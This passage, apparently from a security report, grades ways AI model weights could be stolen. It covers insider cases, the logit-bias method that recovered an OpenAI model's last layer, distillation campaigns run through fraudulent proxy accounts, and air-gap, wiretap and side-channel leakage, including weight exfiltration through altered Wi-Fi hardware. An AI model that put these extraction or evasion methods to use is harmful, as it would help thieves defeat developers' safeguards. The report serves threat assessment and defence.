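In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen material as more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that links thousands of the chips into a supercomputer. It doesn't mention weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defence argued there was no evidence that Ding had meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government.

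The judge, Vince Chhabria, partly agreed. He threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Ding merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

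Ding is appealing, according to MLex (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it went on for almost a year at a company with far better security than most, and a more careful thief might have stayed hidden much longer. The same method would be hopeless for weights, however, because a one-terabyte model is more than 150,000 times larger than two thousand pages of plain text, which come to about six megabytes.

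### xAI and its former engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. He had helped train its Grok models and had access to parts of its technical system. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

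According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. The company found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after the upload and ten days after Li's last day at work, in a routine review of logs from software meant to prevent such transfers. Detection at Google took much longer. xAI says Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and then withheld the password to the most important account.

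These are one side's allegations, and Li denies wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused Li of taking its "entire code base" and that his lawyer conceded a temporary restraining order. xAI lists weights among the secrets it protects, but when it describes the copying, it mentions only "cutting-edge AI technologies".

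xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed an amended version for good in June, ruling that nobody could infer an attempt to extract secrets from ordinary questions about a candidate's past work. OpenAI said Li never worked there.

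A company that can prove its code or weights were copied may still struggle to prove that a rival used them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a rival's model without deep access to the rival's systems. Stolen weights might be easier to recognise, at least if the thief offers the model to the public. Users identified NovelAI's generator from its pictures and Miqu partly from its answers. Further training could make the resemblance harder to see.

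### Other charges over code and chips

In two other American cases, engineers were accused of taking code or chip secrets, but not model weights. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports the social media company X's claim that a dismissed engineering head, Yao Yue, copied six million lines of source code to USB drives and used the code to start a business. In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with taking trade secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies, and with moving some of them to Iran. They alleged that the engineers photographed computer screens to avoid transferring files.

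### Chip secrets at TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, reported in August 2025 that its routine monitoring had found suspicious activity by staff. Taiwanese prosecutors then charged Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and two engineers who had worked at TSMC. The prosecutors said Chen had asked his former colleagues for details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more of TSMC's business. The colleagues photographed the documents. By the prosecutors' account, Chen recruited them without a spy agency's help.

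Photographing a screen avoids almost every control on file transfers, but it only works for information that fits on the screen. If one picture captures 5,000 characters, copying a terabyte would take 200 million pictures, so someone who wants weights needs access to the file itself.

Insiders have also sold secrets to governments. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which had rewarded him with a luxury watch and $300,000. Prosecutors said that another Twitter employee recruited by the Saudis had looked up data on thousands of accounts. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in 2025 that criminals, too, had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' records.

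### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of secret CIA documents about hacking tools. The thief was Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had helped build such tools and had fallen out with colleagues and managers. The CIA took away his administrator rights in April 2016, but he had secretly kept an administrator session open on a server. Prosecutors said he used it to restore his access, copied backups of the entire tool archive, returned the system to its earlier state and deleted log files. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for this and other crimes, including possession of child abuse images.

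The Vault 7 theft from the CIA is the closest precedent for an insider taking a large model. The CIA's own inquiry estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure is enough to hold the weights of several frontier models. The agency couldn't narrow this range because it hadn't monitored what people did on the internal network that held the archive. The archive was stolen even though that network was cut off from the internet. Backups were the weak point, staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives.

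The inquiry added that if the thief had given the files to a hostile state instead of publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". An AI company that doesn't record who reads its weights could also fail to notice a theft.

Not every insider at a defence organisation needs such skill. The Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Californian company, transferred more than 3,600 files and received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets. The trade secrets covered technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. In an earlier case, from Google's self-driving car project, Anthony Levandowski received an 18-month sentence after pleading guilty to one of 33 counts, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

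### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea places people in foreign companies on a large scale. Its workers apply for remote programming jobs under stolen or invented identities. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running, and the worker controls it from abroad. Christina Chapman ran a "laptop farm" for these workers at her home in Arizona and helped them get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

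Most of these workers seem to want the salary, which goes largely to the North Korean state, but some also steal. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had copied companies' code repositories to their own accounts and demanded money after employers discovered them. In June that year the Justice Department said that participants in one scheme had accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

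KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise deception, hired one of these workers in 2024 for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews and a background check, because the identity belonged to a real American. Security software raised an alarm when the new laptop began loading malware, and KnowBe4 said it lost no data. A new remote programmer at a frontier developer shouldn't be able to read the weights, but one at a small company where every engineer has access to the model storage might be able to steal them.

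### Blackmail

Coercion has the least modern evidence. RAND's examples of extortion are accusations, and coerced employees have strong reasons to keep quiet. But the method is old and well proven. In the 1950s Soviet intelligence photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men at a time when homosexual acts were illegal in Britain. He copied naval secrets for the Soviets under threat of exposure until his arrest in 1962. They also paid him, so even this case isn't purely one of coercion. Soviet intelligence used sexual blackmail against other Western officials too.

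### Expert opinion and the small number of proven cases

Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence methods, and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedure, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, but they were judging the theft of research ideas. An amateur can learn an idea over a drink with a researcher, who may not notice having given anything away. An insider can't reveal a terabyte of weights by accident, and would have to copy them deliberately and risk prison. The rating therefore probably overstates how easily an amateur could get weights this way.

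RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study of model weight security. Only two specialised in insider threats, but 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who should know how many of their colleagues can access the weights.

The proven cases are far fewer than these opinions might suggest. Courts have convicted one person in the AI cases described here. He took documents, not weights, and his appeal is pending. LLaMA and Miqu are proven leaks of weights, but they came from people outside the companies that made the models. AI researchers often change employers, so if many of them took weights along, one might expect at least one lawsuit alleging it. The lack of such a lawsuit is some evidence that employees rarely steal weights, but it isn't strong evidence, because companies can settle quietly and may not notice the theft.

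Routine monitoring exposed the copying at TSMC and, by xAI's account, at xAI, but Google found most of Ding's uploads only after his investor pitch, and the CIA learned of its loss when WikiLeaks published it. Insider theft of code and documents is therefore an established danger, while the danger of insiders stealing weights depends heavily on how many people can read the whole file. If dozens of engineers can, bribing one of them may well be cheaper than hacking the company.

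### Grades

Ding's case counts as a breach of an AI company because he took material about the systems that train Google's models. The grade for people who pass on weights they received with permission is separate from the grades below and stays at 1.

| Kind of insider | Strongest case | What the insider took | Grade | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves for a rival or a start-up | Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data-centre software | 2 | Repeated |
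| Recruited or paid | Twitter, 2014–15; TSMC, 2023–25 | Users' data; chip-process secrets | 3 | Repeated |
| Coerced | John Vassall, 1950s to 1962 | Naval secrets, on paper | 3 | Repeated |
| Placed from the start | North Korean remote workers | Source code and export-controlled files | 3 | Routine |

Schulte doesn't fit any of the four kinds, since he acted out of resentment and nobody is known to have recruited him. His case gets grade 3 as theft by a disgruntled employee. The North Korean method would move up to grade 2 if the defence contractor counted as an AI company. The xAI case can't raise a grade while Li disputes it. A ruling against him would raise the first row above grade 2 only if it found that he had taken weights.

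## Copying a model through its public interface

Anyone who can open an account with an AI company can query its model. The answers depend on the weights, so a customer learns something about the weights without bribing an employee or breaking into a server. Model extraction calculates weight values from the answers, while distillation trains another model on the answers.

Many writers treat distillation and model extraction as the same thing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says distillation attacks are "also known as model extraction attacks". Researchers more often separate them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's behaviour from recovering its internal parts. The distinction matters because the evidence for each is different. The only public extraction from a large commercial model recovered a single layer, with the owner's permission, while American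 companies report distillation through millions of unauthorised requests.

### One layer of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

A language model picks each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights, W, to produce the scores:

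scores = W × hidden state

The hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. In the largest LLaMA model, it has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 scores therefore can't vary independently. For every prompt, they are a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns of W.

An attacker collects the scores for slightly more than 8,192 random prompts, then uses standard linear algebra to count the separate patterns in the scores and recover those patterns. The count is the model's width. The attacker gets the patterns only as W multiplied by an unknown square matrix, because many sets of patterns can produce the same scores.

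No commercial interface the team knew of showed customers all the scores, so the team had to get them indirectly. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The team gave the same large bonus to four tokens, which put them in the top five alongside the token that normally ranked first. The team then subtracted the bonus from the gap between each of the four tokens and the normal top token, which gave each one's true score relative to that top token. The team could repeat this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time.

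| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment beforehand and confirmed that the widths were right. To keep the GPT-3.5 models' weights secure, the team didn't extract their last layer, and it deleted all data from the attack. Despite the low prices, the team estimated that extracting the last layer of a GPT-3.5 model would take up to 400 million queries, which a provider that monitors its traffic has a fair chance of noticing.

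OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on. The attack is ten times cheaper when a customer can add bonuses and see probabilities in the same request, so one simple defence is to forbid that combination. This doesn't prevent the attack completely, since Carlini and colleagues also found slower methods that need only the bonuses.

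Nobody appears to have published an extraction that goes further. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of security in commercial language models, with searches up to June 2026, and still gives the 2024 attack as the example of exact extraction. This is good evidence about published research, but weaker evidence about what a rival or a spy agency can do, because neither would have a reason to publish.

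#### The rest of the weights

The last layer of the largest LLaMA model contains 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the model's 65 billion. The share shrinks as models get wider, because doubling the width doubles the number of weights in the last layer but roughly quadruples the number in each earlier layer.

The method can't simply continue to the next layer. The last step is a plain multiplication, which can be worked out with linear algebra, but the earlier layers have nonlinear operations between them, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past these. Other researchers had already extracted whole networks, but only small ones of a simpler kind. Carlini's team did not expect to copy an entire commercial model and saw no immediate practical use for the one layer, although a model's width gives a rival a hint about its total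 size.

Model extraction therefore gets grade 4. It has no frequency label, because there is no known use by an attacker.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers, and trains a "student" model on them. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write exercises for it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

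The number of examples can be small. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train a 72-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

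The student model in this example could already hold a conversation before distillation added particular skills to it. A thief with a stolen weight file doesn't need a student model.

### The campaigns Anthropic described

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

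| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | What Anthropic says led to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, answering political questions in ways that censors would accept | Request data that pointed to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
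| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax made about four-fifths of the requests. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, made less than 1%, but its 150,000 exchanges were still about 14 times the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai project.

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large networks of accounts. Unlike the LLMjacking gangs, these services open fraudulent accounts of their own. One network ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all three campaigns, the average account made only about 700 exchanges, which an honest programmer might make in a few weeks. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent thousands of nearly identical prompts aimed at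 the same narrow skill.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is Anthropic's most persuasive detail, because an ordinary reseller's customers would probably not switch so quickly or in such a coordinated way.

The post contains no logs, account names or network addresses, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. It also doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic couldn't quantify the gain precisely but called it "meaningful" and "substantial". The three companies had not replied to Fox News. Anthropic had an interest in the accusation, since it competes with all three and used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

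Other American developers reported similar activity that month. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its own traffic.

### The September advisory

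Seven months later the American government made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

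The agencies describe the methods in more detail than Anthropic did. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They spread requests across several routes, going through the American companies' own interfaces, through cloud providers and through resellers, and used software that switched routes whenever one was blocked. They also tested the quality of the answers, in case the American company had started to deliberately make them worse.

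The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory lists the models each company targeted. Some of the details conflict. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used answers from 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not exist until August and September of that year. DeepSeek released later versions of R1 and V3, which could explain part of the mismatch, but the agencies don't mention them.

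The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, and it lists one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These oddities suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely and that the number of models isn't a good measure of how much anyone copied, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

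More importantly, the agencies don't explain how investigators traced the requests to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, though they do describe what each company took. Anthropic at least named the kinds of data it used for attribution. The agencies may well have better evidence, including secret intelligence, but a reader can't tell.

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers, who had no reason to invent a dependence on American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, and AsiaOne describes an Alibaba paper in which researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models. These papers confirm that the practice is common, but they contain nothing about fraudulent accounts or the totals the agencies give.

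### The Chinese defence and the law

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. The Chinese embassy had called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

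The officials are right that the technique is standard, and both Anthropic and the American agencies describe it as legitimate in itself. According to another Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, the dispute is about extraction without permission. It is also not illegal, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. A company that ignores those terms breaks a contract. American officials warned in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

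Critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use, while Anthropic had closed its service to Chinese companies.

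#### How much of the gap distillation explains

The two sides disagree most about how much the Chinese companies gained. The American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which is compatible with either view.

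In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but wrote that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have published innovations that American researchers recognise.

The scale and sophistication of the campaigns don't establish that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, although the agencies argue that they do. A company can get a modest improvement from millions of requests, or a large one from a few thousand well-chosen answers. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without the American models' answers, but nobody has published one for any of the six companies. Chan's view fits the public evidence best, but that evidence doesn't rule out a large contribution from distillation,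 particularly to coding and tool use.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation campaigns.

### Whether distillation is weight theft

The argument for calling distillation theft is that it gives the distiller some of the model's abilities, which are what a thief would want from the weights, at a fraction of the cost of developing them. The resulting model then runs beyond the original company's reach, as stolen weights would, and Anthropic expects such models to lack the original's safeguards. RAND includes distillation in its list of attack vectors for similar reasons. If distillation doesn't count as theft, a company could have a perfect record of weight security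 while competitors acquire much of what its model can do.

The opposing argument is that the owner still has the only copy of the weights. Even in principle, the requests could hardly have transferred a large model's weights. Ten billion tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can contain at most about 21 gigabytes of information, and ordinary text contains far less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* explicitly excludes distillation from the thefts it studies.

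Distillation also produces only a partial copy. AsiaOne notes that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The distiller needs a capable student model, which learns mainly the skills the distiller asks about. A distiller can't query an unreleased model, but an intruder in the owner's storage could steal it. A distiller also depends on continued access, as MiniMax did when it switched to Anthropic's new model, whereas a stolen file keeps working after the owner discovers the theft.

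Defences against this kind of copying differ almost completely from defences against theft of the weights. Limiting who can read the weight files doesn't stop a paying customer from copying the model through its interface. Anthropic responded to distillation by checking new accounts more strictly, using software that looks for coordinated requests, and sharing information with other companies. The agencies recommend similar measures, and also that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers might then get worse answers without knowing that the company suspects them.

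Software that spots coordinated accounts could also help against actual weight theft in one case. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers an intruder who has already taken control of a server and sends the weights out through answers to fake accounts. With 20,000 accounts, as in the network that Anthropic found, each would have to receive only 50 megabytes of a one-terabyte model. Spotting these accounts could only be a last barrier, because the intruder would already have got past the others.

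The grade for distillation depends on which of these arguments one accepts, so the table gives both answers:

| Method and reading | Grade | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 4 | None known |
| Distillation, if copying abilities counts as taking the model | 1 | Repeated |
| Distillation, if only the weights themselves count | None | Not applicable |

Under the broad reading, distillation gets grade 1 because the victims and the American government confirm it. It counts as "repeated" because they attribute it to several companies. Under the rule for confirmed cases, the Chinese denials don't make the case disputed, because the accusations don't rest on anonymous sources. The campaigns would also fit ATLAS's "realized" label, which doesn't depend on what the attacker took.

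Under the strict reading, distillation has no grade because it doesn't obtain the weights, however widely it is used. The distillers' accounts gave them only the access an ordinary customer has and brought them no closer to the weight files, although one could argue for grade 2 because they gained that access under false names.

The strict reading is better for deciding how to protect weights. Including distillation in that ranking at grade 1 would draw money towards account checks and away from securing the storage and servers that hold the weights. A company that also wants to protect its lead over competitors has good reason to pay for those checks, but as a separate expense.

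## Physical entry, wiretaps and electronic leakage

The methods in this section range from walking into an office to picking up the faint signals that computers give off. Most need someone near the machines, or a state with unusual resources and legal powers, whereas distillation can be done from any country with an internet connection. No public case links any of these methods to a loss of model weights, and the best evidence that they are used comes from cases involving banks, embassies and armies.

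### Entering the building

Someone with physical access to a computer can copy its disk, steal the machine or plant a recorder. Encrypting the disk helps against copying and theft, but RAND points out that a planted recorder can capture the password the next time a legitimate user types it.

Criminals used this method in 2004 at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. RAND says they posed as night cleaners, which is probably wrong. iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui* mentions an early report that cleaners had fitted recording hardware, along with an official denial. But Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, said in The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009) that a security supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue, let two hackers in and told colleagues who challenged him that they had come for a card game.

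The hackers installed a commercial program of the kind parents use to monitor their children's computers. Antivirus software ignored it because it was a legitimate product, Kirby told The Register, and network monitoring didn't detect it because it sent no data out. It saved keystrokes and screenshots in a file on the same computer. According to iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*, O'Donoghue let the hackers back in three or four weeks later to collect the files. He had also turned down the sensitivity of the motion-activated cameras, but missed two or three of them.

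The hackers used files from two computers to get two logins for the bank's payment system, one for an ordinary user and one for a supervisor who had to authorise transfers. They tried to send £229 million abroad and failed only because they filled in a field wrongly. O'Donoghue and both hackers later admitted conspiracy to steal.

The case is therefore good evidence that a recruited guard can get intruders in, but not that a cleaner's disguise works. It also exposes a weakness in rules that require two people's approval, because the hackers had recorded both logins and didn't have to persuade the second person.

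Employees' homes are usually easier to enter than offices. In 2005 FBI agents with a court order secretly searched the New Jersey home of two Russian spies, copied their computer disks, and photographed a sheet of paper with a 27-character password on it. The password opened the program the spies used to hide messages to Moscow, so the agents did not need to break the spies' strong encryption.

RAND reports that almost 12 per cent of more than 20,000 publicly listed American data breaches had a physical element, though that category may include more than break-ins.

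### Planted devices

An intruder can leave a device behind, or someone else can unknowingly bring one in. RAND mentions an $80 USB drive that types commands as if it were a keyboard, and a $180 charging cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. An attacker can leave these devices in a car park or lift for someone to plug in.

RAND's main example is Agent.btz, malware that spread through American military networks in 2008. RAND says it came from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. In 2010 William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, confirmed that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malware on a flash drive and that someone had inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the region, but he didn't mention a car park. Lynn said the malware had spread to classified systems and could send data abroad from them,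 but he didn't say that it had.

Firmer evidence of loss comes from the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. In 1984 the NSA found Soviet bugs inside 16 electric typewriters used there. Each bug sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text out by radio in short bursts. The first had been in place since 1976.

### Crossing an air gap

Staff on an air-gapped network still have to bring in updates and take out results. Attackers typically infect an ordinary office computer and wait for someone to connect a USB drive to it. The malware copies itself to the drive. When someone plugs the drive into a computer on the isolated network, the malware searches for files and hides copies on the drive. It sends them to the attackers once the drive is back in an internet-connected computer.

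The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware families then known to have attacked isolated networks, using findings from more than ten organisations. All 17 were for espionage, and all moved data by USB drive. Almost half could run automatically when someone plugged in the drive, according to RAND. The oldest dates from 2005, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody described it publicly until 2014.

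Later attacks followed the same pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from isolated government systems in Europe at least three times.

Stuxnet is the most famous of the 17, but it is weaker evidence for theft because its main task was to get a small program into the target's systems, whereas stealing weights requires getting a very large file out. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged centrifuges by changing their speed. It also collected information about engineering projects. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Outsiders have analysed the program, so there is little doubt about what it did, but it is less clear how the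 first copy got in. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that a mechanic plugged in a USB device.

A USB drive that writes 100 megabytes a second could copy a terabyte in under three hours, so the size of that file is less of an obstacle than it seems. Hiding that much data on an unwitting person's drive would be much harder, so a thief would probably need a willing insider. Schulte apparently copied the CIA's tool archive from an isolated network in much this way.

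Networks meant to be isolated can also be connected to the outside without their owners knowing. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on classified American networks found unintended outside connections about 300 times a year.

### Wiretaps

A wiretap copies data passing along a cable or through a telephone exchange. Because it can collect data as fast as the line carries it, a wiretap could in principle capture a whole model while the owner transfers the model between sites.

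The closest precedent comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were tapping the private cables that connected Google's and Yahoo's data centres. According to one internal document, this produced more than 180 million new records in 30 days. Google had encrypted its customers' connections but not yet all the traffic between its data centres. It soon encrypted that traffic too, so that anyone tapping the cables would get scrambled data.

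States can often order companies to allow wiretaps. Before Myanmar's coup in February 2021, officials told telecoms companies and internet providers to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls, read messages and locate users without the companies' help, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2021). One executive said they had been told they could not refuse. An AI company whose data passes through such a country would have to rely on its own encryption.

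Hidden microphones and lasers that pick up the vibrations of a window are much less useful for stealing weights, though a microphone might pick up a password. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider visual and audio surveillance a serious threat to research ideas, but only a step in a far more complicated operation to steal weights.

### Side channels

A computer's power use and emissions vary slightly with what it is calculating, so someone who measures them closely can sometimes work out what it is processing.

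Intelligence agencies have known since the Second World War that equipment can leak the information it processes. An engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that a cipher machine caused spikes on an instrument across the room. Bell then recorded signals from an American army cipher office across a street, about 25 metres away, and recovered roughly three-quarters of the text, according to an NSA history declassified in 2007. Bell was demonstrating the problem to a customer, but spies later used similar methods. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, wrote in his memoirs that MI5 listened to the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine in London during the Suez crisis of 1956. The clicks as a clerk reset the wheels revealed enough of the settings to help British codebreakers read the messages. RAND describes a CIA operation that used microphones in an office below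 an Egyptian embassy.

#### Why the key is enough

A side channel is usually far too slow to leak a whole model. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years to leak. But if the weights are encrypted, the key is typically only 256 bits long, and the same channel would leak it in just over four minutes.

A thief who learns the decryption key through a side channel would still need a copy of the encrypted file, perhaps from a badly guarded backup. A side channel can therefore make the loss of such a copy serious when it would otherwise be harmless. It might also reveal a login key that lets the thief open the weights with a staff member's access.

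Researchers have recovered keys this way many times. RAND cites one experiment that used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room, and another that identified passwords from the sound of typing picked up by a phone. These are laboratory results, so they don't show how well the methods would work in a data centre full of identical machines and loud fans.

#### Graphics processors and altered hardware

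Graphics chips may also leak information through their temperature, sound and power use, or through parts that several programs share. RAND considers them more vulnerable than older kinds of chip because they are relatively new. However, *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) says that most side-channel attacks on AI hardware require the attacker to have the device in a laboratory. The LeftoverLocals attack needed only a program on the same machine, and it recovered a small part of a public model.

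Barbaza and colleagues avoided that requirement by altering the hardware so that it transmits the weights. Their target is a wireless device that runs a model on its own chip, as a camera might. Every Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver tune in. The altered device encodes one byte of the weights in this pattern by weakening parts of it by 15 per cent. An ordinary receiver works normally and doesn't detect the change, but an attacker with a modified receiver can read the byte within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors.

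At full traffic this leaks about 3,105 bytes per second. The largest model tested, at 22 megabytes, would take just under two hours to leak. With a weak signal, the attacker would have to collect nine copies to correct the errors, which would take about 18 hours. At the full rate, a terabyte would take about ten years and a 256-bit key about a hundredth of a second.

The experiment demonstrated only the transmission step of a theft, because the team's circuit board had no room for an AI chip and they supplied the weights from outside. A real attacker would have to be the device's designer or manufacturer, or have their help. Data-centre servers normally communicate by cable, so the method is a greater threat to small models in consumer devices than to frontier models.

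### Opening protected hardware

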